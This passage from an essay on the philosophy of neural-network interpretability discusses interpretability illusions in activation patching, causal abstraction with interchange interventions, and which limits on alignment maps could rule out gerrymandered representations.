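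In a second experiment, they got a larger model, GPT-2 XL, to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" by replacing activations along one direction in an MLP. The effect also disappeared without the ignored part. They think this explains why other researchers could edit facts in layers where the model didn't seem to store them.

### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend distributed alignment search, which several of them developed. They point out that one can describe the three-unit network as computing x − x + x. The part of its activations along (1, 1, 0) contributes x to the output, the part along (1, −1, 0) contributes −x, and the third unit contributes x. On this description, (1, 1, 0) always carried the input, but (1, −1, 0) cancelled its contribution. The edit changed only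 the part along (1, 1, 0), so the two no longer cancelled.

Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction between real and illusory directions is artificial in the three-unit network, because one can rotate the axes so that (1, 1, 0) takes the place of the third unit. In GPT-2, however, such a rotation would mix the activations of different components, which seem to have different functions. Makelov and colleagues also doubt that strong signals often cancel out almost exactly. They argue that nearly every MLP between two components that share a feature would contain such a direction, and that it would be surprising if all these MLPs were involved in the task. They admit that they have no definition of a true explanation that would settle the matter.

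Wu and colleagues also object to the test of removing the ignored part. They calculate that it would make even the third unit look illusory, since the edited output would fall from 5 to 1.8. But the formula for the edit requires a vector of length 1, and the remaining vector in their calculation is shorter. With the right length, the output is 5, so their calculation fails. The test still doesn't distinguish the third unit from (1, 1, 0) in this network, because both give 5. The output depends only on the activations' position along (0, 2, 1), so removing the ignored part of either direction leaves the direction (0, 2, 1).

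Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiments is stronger. The direction in GPT-2's MLP made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. But Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so halving the model's preference is a large effect for one component. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, the output did change, but each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts, so Wu and colleagues say it might only mean "return the other sentence's answer".

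The direction that Makelov and colleagues tested on new names and sentences rarely changed the model's choice, and the directions that did change it were not tested on new facts. The three-unit network shows that a direction can pass Cao's test through a route the network does not otherwise use, but neither experiment shows a direction in a real model that fully passes the test and keeps working on new inputs.

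### Matching a network to an algorithm

Besides directions, researchers can use more flexible ways to select what to change in a network. In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm with named intermediate steps and test whether the network's internal states behave like those steps.

For example, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, study a task with four inputs, split into two pairs. The answer is "yes" if the inputs match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. For the inputs A, A, B, C, only the first pair matches, so the answer is "no". If we replace the result for the first pair with the one from A, B, C, C, neither pair counts as matching, and the algorithm's answer becomes "yes".

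An *interchange intervention* makes the corresponding change in the network:

1. Run the network on the second input, and use a reversible function φ, called an alignment map, to convert its activation vector into new coordinates.
2. Run the network on the first input and convert its activation vector in the same way.
3. Replace the coordinates assigned to "the first pair match" with those from the second input.
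4. Convert the result back into an activation vector with φ⁻¹, and let the network finish.

If the network now outputs "yes", its output matches the algorithm's. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps for which the two outputs match. Replacing activations along a direction is the special case in which φ rotates the axes and the researcher swaps one coordinate.

### How the boy-or-keys group can pass

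The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear. Suppose the researcher proposes a new algorithm that gives the boy-or-keys group a more complicated role. In this algorithm, the toy network computes whether the noun is a form of "key" and whether the sentence belongs to the group, then outputs a plural verb if both are true or both are false.

| Subject | Activation vector | Form of "key"? | In the group? | Verb |
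|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boy | (1, 2) | No | Yes | Singular |
| The key | (3, 5) | Yes | No | Singular |
| The boys | (2, 0) | No | No | Plural |
| The keys | (5, 3) | Yes | Yes | Plural |

The algorithm gets every verb right. To test it, she runs the network on "The boy" but takes the answer about the group from "The key". Both answers are now "no", so the algorithm predicts a plural verb. If φ converts each vector into its row's two answers, φ⁻¹ converts "no, no" into (2, 0), the vector for "The boys". The network then writes a plural verb, as predicted. All sixteen swaps work, because each combination of answers belongs to one of the four vectors.

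She couldn't have done this by swapping the part along a single direction. Whether the verb for "The boy" changed would then depend only on how far the other sentence's vector lies along that direction. A cutoff along it would have to separate "the boy" and "the keys" from "the key" and "the boys", which no straight line can do.

An alignment map determines the new activation vector, and a flexible one can produce whichever vector makes the network write the predicted verb. Cao's defender therefore can't reuse the earlier reply that a probe plays no part in the later layers' computation, so what the probe has learned can't make them write "bark".

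### The theorem and the untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues prove that this is always possible under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At each layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps, with at least one to spare in each layer.
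- The network already solves the task.

The theorem implies that such a network can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm that gives the same answers. An unrestricted causal abstraction therefore provides no information beyond the network's ordinary behaviour.

The proof works because the activations determine the input. The map can therefore contain the algorithm's calculations, record earlier steps in the spare units, and select a vector that produces the required output after each swap. The second assumption is plausible for language models, because Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost always get different vectors. The third can fail in principle, because some models can't make every word in their vocabulary the most likely one.

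The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the map. But the flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues trained often succeeded even on networks that couldn't do the task. On the task about matching pairs, the most complex map reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network. On the task about names, maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained Pythia models. An untrained network has learned nothing that could explain that score, so the map must have supplied what the network lacked.

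Sutter and colleagues also followed a Pythia model with 410 million parameters through training. The model began to learn the task about names around step 3,000, but their most complex map was almost perfectly accurate at every stage, even before then. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. This seems to favour linear maps, and Sutter and colleagues share that intuition, but they say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes did better than the model, so they may have learned part of the task too.

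Some attempts failed. One algorithm for the matching task copies the first input before working out the answer, and its accuracy stayed around 50% even with a flexible map. A map for the task about names failed on names that were not in its training data. It had apparently learned something about particular names rather than a general way to exchange the algorithm's steps.

### More than one explanation

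Even a restricted map may not give a unique explanation. According to Sutter and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it. The three-unit network is a simple example of the second case, since both the third unit and the direction (1, 1, 0) can be aligned with "the input".

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability researchers should expect their evidence usually to identify an *equivalence class*, a set of explanations that the available tests can't tell apart. For instance, if sentiment and topic always change together in a researcher's data, she can't identify either one separately. A successful intervention shows that changing a state affects the output under the tested conditions, but not that the state is *the* mechanism.

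The possible interactions also limit what a researcher can identify. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though one is magnetised and only a magnet reveals the difference. This resembles Cao's view that candidates are relative to a probe, but the filings already differed before anyone brought a magnet, and the tools only affect which differences we can discover.

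Neuroscientists can face a choice between explanations before they intervene. Retinal neurons respond to pressure as well as light, so the hypothesis that they represent "light or pressure" fits their responses better than the hypothesis that they represent light alone. Yet few people would conclude that the retina is partly an organ of touch. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2023), in *Do Retinal Neurons Also Represent Somatosensory Inputs?*, argue that neurons' responses aren't enough to determine what the neurons do. They present this as a difficulty specific to the cognitive sciences.

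Looking at effects helps in this case. Pressure causes flashes, as we would expect if the neurons' role is to signal light and the pressure has triggered them by mistake. But this conclusion assumes that the relevant effect is what the person sees. If a researcher counted only whether the neurons affect later activity, both hypotheses would pass.

### Limits on manipulation

Cao's defender can accept all this and add limits to the manipulation requirement. They could require that the map be linear, that the effect extend to new inputs, that the edited activations stay close to those the network normally produces, and that the researcher state the candidate's role before testing it. The table shows how these limits apply to the cases above.

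| Candidate | Linear map? | Works on new inputs? | Normal activations? | Role stated first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction (1, 1, 0) | Yes | Yes | Depends on the measure | Yes |
| Direction in GPT-2's MLP | Yes | Yes, but weakly | No | Yes |
| Boy-or-keys group | No | No, the map covers four nouns | Yes | No, she changed it after a failure |
| Flexible maps on Pythia | No | Not on new names | Not reported | Yes |

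No single limit excludes every doubtful candidate. For example, the boy-or-keys edits always produce ordinary activation vectors, and the direction (1, 1, 0) works for any input.

The limit on activations is also hard to state precisely. In the three-unit network, normal activations have the form (x, 0, x). Copying the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), which is 2.83 units from the nearest normal vector. The edit along (1, 1, 0) gives (3, 2, 1), which is only 2.45 units away, so a limit on distance would favour the supposedly illusory direction. A limit on each unit's range would favour copying instead, because the edit along (1, 1, 0) sets the second unit to 2, and that unit is always 0 in normal runs. But using that limit means treating individual units as special. Both edits would fail Harding's requirement that an edit affect every plausible decoder, since each leaves a unit from which a probe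 could still read 1.

As a more practical safeguard, Makelov and colleagues recommend looking for directions in bottlenecks such as the residual stream. At a given position, information from earlier layers has to pass through it, so an edit there has less room to bypass the normal route. They also advise checking a direction against what is known about the components that write to it and read from it. Their direction in GPT-2's residual stream did well on these checks.

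### Who sets the limits?

The requirement to state a role in advance constrains only the investigator, by stopping her from revising the role until it fits the results. The network works the same way whether she predicted an effect or noticed it afterwards.

Allowing only linear maps makes an assumption about the network that can be wrong. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some language models encode the days of the week around a circle. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the relevant features are linear. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how complex the maps may be. The same difficulty arises in choosing a family of decoders to measure usable information.

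For the other two limits, the investigator decides which inputs count as new and how to measure distance from normal activations, but whether an edit passes also depends on the network.

Cao can accept this mixture, since she already lets the investigator's purpose affect what counts as a representation. Using a dormant route may not matter to someone who wants to change where GPT-2 XL places the Eiffel Tower, but it should matter to someone who wants to explain how the model recalls the fact. But Cao would have to add at least some of these limits to her conditions. Without a restriction on mappings, her requirement that the effects fit an assigned role doesn't reliably exclude gerrymandered candidates.

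A realist would treat the limits as ways to find out what the network normally uses. If the output does not normally depend on a route, the realist can deny that the route carries a representation, whatever happens after an edit. The three-unit network is harder, because its weights fit both "the third unit carries the input" and "two copies cancel and a third remains". The realist must either find a reason to prefer one description or accept that nothing settles the question. The case also makes it riskier to infer a representation from successful manipulation, as Nanay does. Drayson's view that such an inference needs a theory seems right here, since we need some account of how the network normally works to interpret the edit.

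Egan treats the choice of content as a gloss, so she would expect interventions to leave it open. But she also thinks that scientists discover which algorithm a system uses, and the theorem implies that interventions can't establish this without some restriction on the mapping, so she needs a restriction as much as Cao does. A sceptic can describe each edit and its effect without deciding which algorithm the network implements, but that description doesn't explain why some edits keep working on new inputs and others fail.
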